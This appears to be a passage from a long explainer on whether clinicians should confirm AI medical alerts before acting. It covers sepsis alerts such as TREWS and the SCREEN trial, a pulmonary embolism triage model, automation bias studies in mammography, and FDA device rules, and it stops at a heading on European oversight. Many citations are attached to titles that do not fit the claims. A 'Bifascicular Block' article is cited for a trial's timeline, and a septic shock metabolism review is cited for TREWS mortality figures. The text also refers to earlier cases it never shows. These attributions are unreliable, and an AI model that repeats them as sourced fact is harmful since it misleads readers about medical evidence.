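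*The new occlusive/non-occlusive MI paradigm to remedy the failure of high risk* (Aslanger and Aggul, 2026) reports that, among patients without diagnostic ST elevation, the new approach identified 63.7% of blocked arteries. The existing criteria for high-risk patients, which another team used on different days, identified 7.1%. The new approach was less specific (79.9%, compared with 96.4%), so more patients without a blockage would have had an emergency angiogram.

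The trial began recruiting in October 2024 and had enrolled 6,007 patients. *Bifascicular Block Associated With Myocardial Infarction* gives 2026 as the expected year for the trial's main result, the one-year outcomes, but the investigators do not appear to have published them by early October 2026.

The trial will not isolate the effect of the software. Doctors on the new approach also use ultrasound of the heart, blood tests and their own judgement to look for blockages, and they treat patients sooner when they find one. A good result would support the whole approach, in which a cardiologist confirms the app's reading before treatment. No group in the trial goes to the catheter laboratory on the app's reading alone.

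## Sepsis: alerts that wait for a clinician to confirm them

Sepsis has no test equivalent to the angiogram, which can show later whether a cardiologist was right to cancel a heart attack call-out. Clinicians at five Johns Hopkins hospitals evaluated more than 28,000 sepsis alerts in two years, but researchers still disagree about whether confirming an alert quickly saved lives.

### Why no single test confirms sepsis

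In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. The signs include fast breathing, low blood pressure, confusion and failing kidneys, all of which can have other causes, such as heart failure or bleeding. A blood culture can show bacteria in the blood, but the bacteria take a day or more to grow, and many patients with sepsis have a negative culture. Lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen, is quicker to measure but also rises in other illnesses. A doctor has to decide from all these clues whether the patient has sepsis, usually before the culture result is back.

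Patients with sepsis are more likely to die the longer they wait for antibiotics. But antibiotics can damage the kidneys, promote bacterial resistance and lead to dangerous gut infections with *Clostridioides difficile*. Standard sepsis treatment also includes large volumes of fluid, which doctors hesitate to give to people with heart failure or kidney disease.

### How clinicians answer a TREWS alert

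The Johns Hopkins system, TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), estimates the risk of sepsis from vital signs, laboratory results, notes and medical history in the hospital's electronic records. An alert appears as an icon in the clinician's patient list, with no pop-up or pager message. According to Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, the clinician then opens a page that lists the measurements behind the alert, with the most important ones starred. The clinician confirms that the patient has sepsis, dismisses the alert, or pauses it until more information is available. The same page has a section for ordering treatment. TREWS does not order anything itself, so it is a check-first system.

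The check also delays the alert itself. Clinicians wanted to be able to verify an alert at the bedside, so the developers made TREWS wait until the patient's record showed a sign of organ failure. Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses at one of the hospitals and concluded that clinicians may reject alerts that come before any symptom they can see. They do not report how much earlier the alerts would have come without the wait.

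### What clinicians confirmed and dismissed

TREWS monitored 469,419 hospital visits and sent alerts for 31,591 of them. Clinicians evaluated 53% of the alerts within one hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. That is a high response rate, since Henry and colleagues report that users of most such systems respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts. The recorded times are approximate, because clinicians could treat a patient without entering anything in TREWS.

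Clinicians confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated. To judge those decisions, researchers went back through the records and counted a patient as septic if evidence of suspected infection and of new organ failure appeared within 48 hours of each other. Clinicians had confirmed 71% of the evaluated alerts on these patients. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| Evaluated alerts | Confirmed | Dismissed | Share dismissed |
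|---|---|---|---|
| Patient later judged to have sepsis | 5,388 | about 2,200 | 29% |
| Patient not judged to have sepsis | about 5,260 | about 15,400 | 75% |

Clinicians dismissed about seven false alarms for every true case of sepsis they dismissed. In the break-even formula, *s* would be about 0.75 and *m* about 0.29. Treating every flagged patient immediately would be better if wrongly dismissing a patient with sepsis did more than about seven times as much harm as treating someone needlessly. That threshold assumes the delay does not harm patients whose alerts are confirmed, and any such harm would lower it.

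Both harms are hard to estimate. A patient whose sepsis alert is dismissed is still in hospital, where staff may later notice the patient getting worse, so the dismissal often delays treatment further rather than preventing it. Needless treatment can also be brief, because a doctor can stop the antibiotics after a day or two if another diagnosis becomes clear. Some of the 5,260 patients whose alerts clinicians "wrongly" confirmed probably had an infection that needed antibiotics but had not caused the organ failure that would make it sepsis.

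### The 29% that clinicians dismissed

Some of these dismissals were right at the time. A patient whose kidneys fail on Monday and who first shows signs of infection on Tuesday counts as septic in the records, but the clinician who dismissed Monday's alert may have had no reason to suspect an infection. Other patients may never have had sepsis, because several other illnesses can look like it in the records.

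The researchers tried to exclude such lookalikes. They started with septic patients who had no antibiotic order before the alert and whose alert a clinician had evaluated within three hours. They then kept only those who went on to receive antibiotics for at least four days in a row, or until they died or moved to a hospice or another hospital. Clinicians had dismissed 712 of these 2,463 alerts, again 29%. The percentages may match by coincidence, since leaving out patients already on antibiotics also removes many of the easiest cases to confirm. Even so, clinicians dismissed alerts on hundreds of patients who later had a substantial course of antibiotics.

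Clinicians were more likely to dismiss the alert if the patient was younger, lacked typical symptoms or was severely ill in general, all of which make sepsis harder to recognise. But they also dismissed more alerts between 3 pm and 7 am, even after adjustment for the patient's condition. The time of day should have little effect on whether a patient has sepsis, so some of these dismissals were probably due to workload. Emergency department staff and clinicians who had recently used TREWS dismissed fewer alerts.

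The true share of wrongful dismissals could also be higher than recorded, because the definition of sepsis relies partly on what doctors ordered. If a clinician dismissed an alert and nobody then looked for or treated an infection, the patient may not count as septic, and the dismissal would appear in the table as correct. The skin cancer data had the same weakness.

### Quick confirmation and survival

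The TREWS outcome study covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before their first antibiotics. Clinicians confirmed 4,220 of the alerts within three hours. They confirmed the other 2,657 later, dismissed them or never responded. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, reports that after adjustment, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed within three hours. This is a relative reduction of 18.7%, or about 14 deaths per 100 patients instead of 18.

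The researchers adjusted for demographics, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and severity. But clinicians chose which alerts to confirm quickly, and a doctor who already suspects sepsis will probably both confirm the alert and treat the patient sooner. In that case, the alert might not have affected how soon the doctor did either.

Quick confirmation would most obviously save lives by getting patients antibiotics earlier. In a related analysis, it was associated with a first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner. If that alone explained the difference in mortality, each hour of delay would have to raise the death rate by nearly two percentage points. Slow confirmation also doesn't explain all of the 1.85 hours, because the slower group includes patients whose doctors had decided they did not have sepsis and so had less reason to order antibiotics.

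### An alert that fires at random

Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022) showed in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls* how such a gap can arise without any useful alert. Using records of more than 650,000 emergency department visits in two health systems, they simulated an alert by tossing a coin repeatedly from the time each patient was triaged and firing the alert at the first head. They then assigned 60% of the patients who already had a lactate result above 1 mmol/L to a group representing quick confirmation, and everyone else to the comparison group.

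No clinician saw these alerts, yet mortality in one health system was 3.3% in the "quick" group and 6.4% in the comparison group. In the other system, it was 3.6% and 5.1%. The difference remained after adjustment for age, other illnesses, severity and the lactate level. It disappeared only when the researchers adjusted for whether the patient had a lactate result at all. Doctors often measure lactate because they already suspect sepsis, so the simulated groups differed in whether doctors already suspected it.

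The TREWS team replied in *Addressing the ‘coin flip model’ and the role of ‘process of care’* (Adams, Henry and Saria, 2022) that real clinicians would not respond to a random alert in this way. In the simulation, every patient whose alert was confirmed quickly had a lactate result. At Johns Hopkins, clinicians had ordered lactate before the alert for 74% of such patients and 65% of the others, a much smaller difference than in the simulation. The team then repeated its analysis, also adjusting for the time of day, the number of admissions and alerts on the unit, and any orders for lactate, blood cultures or fluids in the 24 hours before the alert. The difference in mortality fell from 3.3 to 2.7 percentage points (1.1 to 4.5).

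This is good evidence against the claim that the whole result is an illusion, but it also confirms that the bias exists. Clinicians had ordered a blood culture before the alert for 70% of the quickly confirmed patients and 51% of the others. An order shows that a doctor had thought of infection, but not how strongly they suspected it. Adjusting for these rough signs of suspicion and for workload removed about a sixth of the difference, and better measures might remove more. Quick confirmation could also be a sign of a well-staffed ward. The new adjustments include the numbers of patients and alerts, but not the number of doctors and nurses on duty.

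Researchers on both sides have commercial interests. Saria founded Bayesian Health, which has a licence agreement with Johns Hopkins, and Nemati and Shashikumar co-founded the start-up Healcisio.

Clinicians had ordered a culture before the TREWS alert for 63% of patients across both groups. In most cases, then, they already suspected an infection, so the alert could save less time.

Even if quick confirmation did prevent all those deaths, that would be a reason to answer alerts faster. It would not justify treating patients on the alert alone, because everyone in the comparison had sepsis. Nemati and colleagues point out that the study reported no data on patients with false alarms, who would bear the harm of needless treatment.

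### The SCREEN trial

A randomised trial can avoid sorting patients by how quickly their doctors responded. SCREEN, a randomised trial published in JAMA in March 2025, ran on the wards of five Saudi hospitals from October 2019 to July 2021. Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues designed it to compare electronic screening with no screening. Its alerts used no machine learning, only a fixed rule called qSOFA, which triggered an alert when a patient had two of three signs within 12 hours. *Early sepsis recognition* lists the signs as fast breathing, confusion and low blood pressure.

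SCREEN had the same stepped-wedge design as the Houston stroke trial, with alerts running silently on each ward until its turn came to make them visible. A visible alert went to the patient's nurse and physician, who had training in how to respond and were expected to acknowledge it, according to NEJM Clinician. Critical Care Reviews gives the results for 60,055 patients:

| Outcome | Visible alerts | Silent alerts | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
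|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93) |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 (0.78 to 0.94) |
| Emergency resuscitation call | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.50) |
| New dialysis or similar treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11 to 1.31) |
| New C. difficile infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03 to 1.65) |
| New multidrug-resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.99) |

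The death rates were almost identical, and the 15% reduction appears only after adjustment. Some adjustment is necessary, because visible alerts came later in the trial, when the pandemic had changed who was in hospital. Covid-19 accounted for 11.8% of admissions with visible alerts and 5.2% with silent ones. But the result depends on how well the statistical model separates the effect of the alerts from the effects of everything else that changed over those two years. A commentary in Sensible Medicine criticised the JAMA article for not discussing the unadjusted difference. The trial counted patients as alive once they had left hospital, even if they died soon afterwards.

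The size of the adjusted benefit is hard to explain by what staff did differently. Critical Care Reviews reports one death prevented for every 206 patients screened, or about 140 deaths in the whole trial. Among patients with an alert, 80.8% started new antibiotics during their ward stay when alerts were visible and 72.2% when they were silent. For fluids within 12 hours, the figures were 14.4% and 6.8%. That means about 370 more patients started antibiotics and 330 more received early fluids. The alerts would have had to prevent one death for every three to five extra patients treated, unless they also sped up treatment for many patients who would have been treated anyway.

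The antibiotic figures do not show that the hospitals used more antibiotics overall. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* reports that alerts occurred in 14.6% of patients on the screened wards, where staff could see the alerts, and 17.6% on the others, where the alerts were silent. Of all ward patients, 11.8% had an alert and new antibiotics on the wards with visible alerts, compared with 12.7% on the wards with silent ones. The average number of days without antibiotics was nearly the same, at 83.8 and 83.9 out of 90.

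If we accept the adjusted reduction in deaths, we should also take the adjusted harms seriously. They were about 40 extra C. difficile infections and 200 extra patients starting dialysis or similar treatment. More antibiotics and fluids could have contributed to these increases, but so could the pandemic.

SCREEN compared wards that had alerts with wards that did not. Clinicians decided whom to treat on both, so the trial does not show whether it is better to check an alert first or act on it at once.

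### Newer sepsis models

The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which issues international guidelines, strongly recommends that all hospitals screen for sepsis. However, Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck (2025), in *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality*, describe the effect of screening on deaths and treatment times as uncertain. For machine-learning models in particular, there is little evidence from patient care. Only three of the 11 studies in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, looked at what happened to patients after an alert. One of the three, a cluster-randomised trial at a single centre in Thailand, compared an alert with no alert, as SCREEN did. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients had antibiotics within an hour of reaching the emergency department, compared with about 60% under usual care.

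A model can score well by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) describes this problem in the widely used Epic Sepsis Model. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but 63% when researchers used data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% when they used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. If a doctor's suspicion prompted the alert, asking that doctor to confirm it adds little.

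The article also reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. Under a check-first rule, an alert that nobody looks at doesn't help the patient. False alarms probably explain part of this, since an outside test of the model in 38,455 hospital stays found a positive predictive value of 12% and a sensitivity of 33%. For TREWS, about 25% of alerts were for patients later judged to have sepsis, and the sensitivity was 82%. The article attributes TREWS's better record partly to the fact that nurses and doctors helped design it. It also calls the outcome study a trial that showed reduced mortality, although the study did not randomise patients.

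Earlier alerts could save more time, but they are harder to check. Dutta, McMurry and Tasi (2026) found that a sepsis model gave some warning before the disease began, but with a high false-positive rate that may limit its usefulness. Before symptoms appear, a clinician has little evidence for deciding which alerts are false. Doctors in the TREWS interviews said that two things might persuade them to act at that stage: clinical trial evidence, and seeing patients develop sepsis after someone had dismissed an alert about them.

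### Nurses as first checkers

A nurse can often reach the bedside before a doctor can. At Johns Hopkins, a nurse could assess a patient with a TREWS alert first and pass the alert to a doctor if the patient had signs of a new or worsening infection or a change in mental state. In SCREEN, nurses acknowledged 73.4% of the visible alerts and physicians 72.3%. But acknowledging an alert does not mean judging it correctly, and neither study compared nurses' judgements with doctors'. It is therefore unclear how many patients with sepsis would be treated later if a nurse could dismiss an alert alone.

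Nurses can save time without that power. An emergency nurse told Henry and colleagues that staff tried to get flagged patients to a doctor sooner and to start some of the work at triage. In a parallel check like this, a nurse could take blood for lactate and a culture as soon as the alert appears, and have the antibiotics ready by the time the doctor decides. TREWS produced about 13 alerts a day at each hospital, roughly ten of them for patients without sepsis. Drawing blood at every alert would therefore mean about ten needless blood draws a day at each hospital, which is far less harmful than ten needless courses of antibiotics.

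## Pulmonary embolism scans: whether the radiologist's check stays independent

Radiologists at one American health system now accept nearly nine in ten of their software's flags for clots in the lungs, whereas clinicians at Johns Hopkins dismissed most of the sepsis alerts they evaluated. A second check justifies the delay only if it catches errors, so it matters whether these radiologists still judge each scan for themselves.

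A pulmonary embolism is a clot that blocks an artery in the lungs, usually after travelling there from a vein in the leg or pelvis. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) puts the death rate above 30% without treatment and below 10% with it. Doctors who suspect an embolism order a CT scan with injected dye. A radiologist then searches hundreds of cross-sections for dark gaps where a clot has kept the dye out.

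### The roll-out at eight sites

The health system introduced an FDA-cleared model at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. The researchers collected 117,063 scans from 2012 to 2024, signed by 389 radiologists, and had the model's results for 53,880 of them. When the model detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the radiologist's list and showed an orange alert with a heat map over the suspicious spot. Other scans kept their place and got a grey mark.

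The researchers measured disagreement by comparing the model's answer with the diagnosis in the radiologist's signed report. They had no independent confirmation of whether the patient had a clot, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the radiologist or the model was wrong when the two disagreed, or whether both were wrong when they agreed.

| | Radiologist diagnosed a clot | Radiologist found no clot |
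|---|---|---|
| Model flagged a clot | about 4,800 | about 940 |
| Model found no clot | about 850 | about 47,300 |

In the first year, radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the model's flags. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then stayed roughly level. When the model found no clot, they disagreed in 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

After five years, some radiologists still rejected half of the AI's flags, while the median radiologist rejected none. That median is less alarming than it looks, because a radiologist can get so few flags in a year that rejecting none is likely to happen by chance. For example, a radiologist who reads 65 of these scans a year gets about seven flags. If they reject 12% of flags on average, they would reject none in about 40% of years.

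### Speed, workload and deaths

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report that the time from ordering a scan to the diagnosis held steady at about 3.6 hours while the number of scans rose by 16%, and that mortality was roughly unchanged. But in their detailed figures, the average time rose by nine minutes, from 3.57 to 3.72 hours, and by 23 minutes for patients with a diagnosed clot. The 16% compares the total number of scans over more than seven years before the roll-out with the total over the two to five years after it. The monthly workload therefore grew by much more than 16%, which makes the nearly steady speed more impressive.

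The share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, too large a difference to put down to chance, although the share who died within a year hardly changed (11.7% and 11.8%). The researchers did not adjust these figures for how ill the patients were. Emergency departments accounted for 75% of scans after the roll-out, up from 56%, so the model may not have caused the rise in 30-day deaths, but the figures can't show that the new way of working was harmless either.

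The model probably did little to speed up diagnosis. In 99.7% of cases, the typical radiologist had already opened the scan before the alert arrived. Radiologists usually signed the report on a flagged scan 17 or 18 minutes after the alert, so acting without their check would save at most about that much out of several hours.

### Justified trust or automation bias

Radiologists may have accepted more flags because they learned that most were right. They may also have stopped looking as hard, which would be automation bias. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals may have encouraged agreement to limit their liability for missed clots.

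The model's flags or the patients may also have changed. The model flagged 10.7% of scans. If that share was the same every year and radiologists simply accepted 18 more of every 100 flags, the share of scans on which they diagnosed a clot should have risen by about 1.9 percentage points. It rose only from 10.1% before the roll-out to 10.3% after it. Fewer false alarms in later years would explain both the steady rate of diagnosis and some of the growing agreement between radiologists and the model.

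To distinguish justified trust from automation bias, experts would have to judge a sample of flagged scans from each year without seeing the model's answer or the first report. If trust was justified, radiologists in later years would reject fewer correct flags but just as many false ones. If they had become biased, they would also accept more false flags. In the break-even formula, justified trust lowers *m* and automation bias lowers *s*. The sample would have to be large, because if a tenth of flags are false, only 100 in a sample of 1,000 can reveal bias.

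Repeat scans provide a little of this evidence. Judging by the published percentages, radiologists rejected the model's flag in about 26 patients who then had another scan within 30 days. On the second scan, the radiologist and the model both found a clot in eight patients and no clot in 17. Some of the eight clots may have formed after the first scan, and patients who get a second scan are unlikely to be typical.

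Knowing the clinician's answer without the model also helps show how often the model misled them. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists assessed the same cases with and without AI. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and in 93 of those the pathologist gave the same wrong answer. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the model, and only 12 had gone from right to wrong, so counting all 93 as automation bias would overstate it. Still, at most 39 of the 120 readings involved a pathologist who was right unaided, so the model misled the pathologist in at least three in ten of those.

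### Where mammogram readers looked

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms unaided, then assessed the same 60 six weeks later with commercial software that marked suspicious areas. The Nottingham team chose the cases so that the software missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked 14 mammograms from women without cancer.

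The software missed 14 cancers. A typical reader found ten of them unaided but only five or six with the software, and the readers' median sensitivity on these cancers fell from 71% to 39%. The readers also searched less with the software, resting their eyes on 0.44 spots a second instead of 0.47. That 6% drop seems too small to explain why a typical reader missed four or five more cancers. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and judged it harmless because the software had not marked it.

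When the software marked a false spot, readers' specificity was 39%, compared with 21% without the software, although they rested their eyes on each spot slightly more briefly (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56). *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes this as a quicker, more superficial review, which doesn't explain why it was more accurate. A case in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests a reason. The software marked three spots on a normal mammogram but scored none of them above 35%. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they read unaided, but only two did with the software. The low scores may have reassured them about something that had worried them.

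The study was small, and its readers were fairly new to the software. They all did the unaided round first, so practice could have affected the second. A Dutch eye-tracking study of 12 radiologists was more favourable to AI. According to RSNA (2025), AI made them more accurate and drew more of their attention to suspicious areas, and Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports no significant change in reading time. The two studies are compatible because software that directs attention helps when the cancer is in the marked area but hurts when it is elsewhere.

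Deferring to the software is therefore a particular risk when clinicians check negative findings, since the check is meant to find what the software missed. But clinicians don't always defer to a negative result, and the English dermatologists often overruled DERM's negative results.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong answers

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on a study in which Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with ratings from AI software. The team had secretly changed 30% of the software's ratings by one step on the usual scale of suspicion. When the radiologists saw the software's rating first, they followed the wrong one in 36.1% of the altered cases. When they gave their own rating first, they changed a correct answer to the wrong one in 33.9%.

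Two other experiments compared readers by experience. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in brain arteries.

| Experiment | Effect of a wrong answer | Least experienced | Middle group | Most experienced |
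|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, mammograms | Share of wrong ratings followed when shown first | 42% | 37% | 30% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | Fall in correct ratings | 60 points | 57 points | 37 points |
| Brain arteries | Fall in "unremarkable" ratings after a false flag | 40 points | 13 points | 0 points |

Experience helped in all three studies, but it is uncertain how much. Each group in Milan had only two readers, and the gap between 42% and 30% could easily be due to chance. In both mammogram experiments, the suggestions were wrong in 30% of the main test cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Readers who see that many errors have more reason to stay alert. In ordinary work, where wrong suggestions would be much rarer, they might follow a larger share of them.

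A larger study found experienced doctors harder to mislead. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a test of an AI tool for skin disease with nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians. The physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to it more. The physicians had to list possible diagnoses, and a wrong diagnosis may be easier to spot than a rating that is off by one step.

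Advice from people can mislead doctors too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate whichever label it carried. A radiologist who can see a colleague's conclusion before reading a scan faces the same risk.

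### Whether people can catch rare errors

A better model is harder to check, because people become less vigilant when they work with a highly reliable system. Knowable Magazine calls this automation complacency. Radiologists overruled about one in 57 of the model's negative answers, and the average radiologist read about ten embolism scans a month. At that rate, a radiologist would find a clot the model had missed about once every six months.

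Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, argues that even if software finds more lung nodules than radiologists do, radiologists will still find some that it missed, as they did with blocked arteries in the brain. The embolism model reads only the scan, but clinicians can also weigh its result against what they know about the patient, such as recent surgery, an earlier clot or a blood test that makes a clot more likely. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that, in the skin study, AI did better on subtle disease, while people did much better when the symptoms were unusual or the image contained unrelated features.

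This is a good argument for a check by someone who has that information and the time to use it, but a weaker one for a hurried second look at the same images. If a negative result does not fit the patient's symptoms, the treating doctor may be better placed than the radiologist to question it.

### Reading before seeing the AI's answer

A clinician who reads the scan first forms an opinion that the model can't have influenced. Everett, Bunning and colleagues measured how much time answering first adds in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, in which seventy doctors worked through written cases with an assistant based on GPT-4. Those who saw its opinion first scored 85% and took 631 seconds per case, while those who answered first scored 82% and took 688 seconds. Neither difference was statistically significant. Among doctors who followed the instructions, answering first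 took 92 seconds longer, a significant difference. The assistant alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it, so deferring to it usually helped, and the trial provides little evidence on whether answering first protects doctors from its wrong answers.

The evidence conflicts on whether seeing the AI's suggestion first makes readers defer to it more. Columbia DBMI reports that it did, even among physicians. In Milan, the order made almost no difference, because readers who had already given the right answer often abandoned it after seeing the AI's suggestion.

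A doctor's answer can also influence the software's. In a sample of cases from the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI assistant's answer included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, but only 3% of the time when the assistant went first. A hospital that wants two independent opinions also has to keep the doctor's answer out of the software's input.

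Even if reading the scan before seeing the AI's result changes few decisions, recording the radiologist's first answer lets a hospital count how often radiologists change a right answer to a wrong one. Jurors may also care which came first if a missed clot leads to a lawsuit. At the eight sites, radiologists had nearly always opened the scan before the alert came, so they could have entered a yes or no in a few seconds. In a parallel check for stroke, the alert could go to everyone except the radiologist, whose reading would then stay independent.

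A warning about doubtful answers takes even less time. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, which contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light based on three other models' ratings of each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light can't flag errors that all the models share.

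### Planted cases and audits

A hospital could plant test cases in the ordinary worklist, using old scans with a known diagnosis and a deliberately wrong AI answer. This would measure how many of the model's errors radiologists catch, and seeing errors more often might keep radiologists alert. None of the experiments above tried this in live reading, so the benefit is unproven.

If one scan in 50 were a test, the eight sites would get roughly 300 results a year, enough to notice a serious decline across the department. The average radiologist would see only two or three, too few to judge anyone individually. Radiologists would have about 2% more scans to read, and a planted flag at the top of the list would make real patients wait several minutes longer. Staff could avoid most of that delay by planting cases at quiet times. They would also have to make sure nobody treated a patient because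 of a planted report.

Audits don't delay treatment because they happen afterwards. Nina Kottler, a radiologist quoted by Knowable Magazine, suggests tracking how often each radiologist accepts the software's answer. If the software is right 95% of the time and a radiologist accepts 99 answers in 100, someone should talk to that radiologist. But accepting 95 in 100 would prove little, because the radiologist could be rejecting five correct answers and accepting all five wrong ones.

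Rereading scans is more informative. Over five years, the radiologists and the embolism model disagreed on about 1,780 scans, or one a day. A colleague could reread each of those the same day, in time to help a patient whose clot the first radiologist had dismissed. Swedish breast screening settles disagreements in a similar way, through consensus meetings. Automation bias can lead radiologists to agree with the model, so the hospital would also have to reread a random sample of scans on which they agreed. The model needs testing too. Paola Clauser, whose editorial Hall quotes, recommends regular tests on local data because a software update can change a model's accuracy without radiologists noticing.

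### Dividing the work

Having a clinician and a model work on the same case may add little accuracy. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), AI assistance raised the average accuracy of 227 radiologists only from about 90.1% to 90.6%. A hospital could instead divide the cases between clinicians and the model, as in the Dutch proposal for mammograms, but then nobody would catch the model's errors in the cases it reads alone.

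Radiologists could not safely skip every scan that the model cleared of embolism. They would have had to read only 11% of the scans, but about 15% of the clots they diagnosed, roughly 850, were in scans the model had cleared. Some of those diagnoses may have been wrong. Few of these patients had another scan within 30 days, but in 54% of those who did, the radiologist and the model agreed that there was no clot. Clots can also clear within a month, though. Of the patients in whom both had found a clot on the first scan, both found one again in only 36%. Even if half of the 850 diagnoses were wrong, the model would have missed about 8% of the real clots, in a disease that often kills untreated patients.

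A confidence cutoff like the Dutch one risks making clinicians miss more cases. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding a model's uncertain answers had this effect, although it reduced the harm from automation bias overall. Clinicians may have taken the lack of an answer as a sign that nothing was wrong, as the Nottingham readers seem to have done with unmarked cancers. The worklist should clearly label cases the model has not answered, and clinicians should have enough time to read them in full.

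## Who answers for the decision: device rules and mock-jury experiments

A hospital that wants to move or drop a second check must know whether regulators have approved the software for that use and who would be liable if a patient were harmed. American and European device rules seldom require a clinician to review every finding. The threat of a lawsuit may influence clinicians more than these rules do, and two experiments with mock jurors suggest in which direction.

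### Triage software in the United States

In 2018 the FDA authorised Viz.AI, the stroke software that the Houston hospitals later used, and created a new class of device for it. Software in this class can identify or prioritise time-sensitive images for clinicians, but it cannot make the diagnosis or pass on anything from its analysis "other than triage and notification", in the FDA's words. Under the regulation, 21 CFR 892.2080, it also cannot remove a scan from the reading list, and the usual reading remains the default for every patient. The rule therefore fits a parallel check, in which the team gathers in response to the alert and a clinician still reads the scan.

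Before selling triage software, the manufacturer must show the FDA that it is substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software* reproduces the regulation, which also requires test results for the software's accuracy and for how well the triage works, such as whether clinicians review prioritised images sooner. Software can meet these requirements without getting anyone treated sooner. In San Francisco, nearly all of the delay came after the radiologist had read the mammogram, and at the eight embolism sites the typical radiologist had almost always opened the scan before the alert arrived.

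The device class limits what manufacturers can claim, but the FDA does not regulate how doctors practise. A stroke team that punctured an artery because of an alert, before anyone had read the scan, would probably break no device rule. But it would be using the software in a way the manufacturer never had to test, and a patient's lawyer would surely point that out.

### Software for urgent decisions

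In the United States, some software that advises clinicians is not legally a medical device, so companies can sell it without FDA review. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is non-binding guidance, explains the four criteria such software must meet. One of them excludes anything that analyses a medical image or an ECG trace, so all the breast, eye, skin, stroke, heart attack and embolism software in the earlier cases would count as a device. Sepsis alerts such as TREWS are harder to classify because they work mainly from vital signs, laboratory results and notes.

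For sepsis alerts, the important criterion is that clinicians must be able to review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails this criterion because clinicians are unlikely to have time to do this, and adds that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. Sepsis treatment is urgent, so a sepsis alert very probably counts as a device, even if it lists the measurements behind it, as TREWS does.

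Under the guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does intend to enforce them if the software predicts an event within the next 24 hours. It makes the same distinction between software that recommends care for chronic back pain and software that does so for back pain after an accident. The law firm Covington notes in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) that the guidance does not specify how soon a decision must be made to count as time-critical. The 2022 version treated urgent software the same way, but under a different criterion.

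This requires the manufacturer to meet the device rules, which usually means submitting the software to the FDA before selling it, but it does not require a clinician to review an urgent alert. Checking the software beforehand makes sense if clinicians have no time to check the reasoning behind each alert. But testing before sale cannot show how often alerts will be right at a particular hospital. The occlusion detector that one emergency department removed had a positive predictive value of at least 95% in the manufacturer's data and 33% in use.

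An urgent decision can also leave more time for a check than the FDA assumes. In Houston, a doctor had plenty of time to read the scan while the team prepared for the procedure.

### Eye screening without a clinician

Also in 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the eye-screening program from the Baltimore trial, to give a result that no clinician has to interpret. The result is a recommendation to primary care staff either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to repeat the screening in a year.

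The FDA therefore has no general rule that a clinician must confirm every finding. The break-even formula helps explain why eye screening was a good place to start. A needless eye examination does little harm, and retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so the next annual screening can still help a patient whom the software wrongly clears.

### The European duty to oversee

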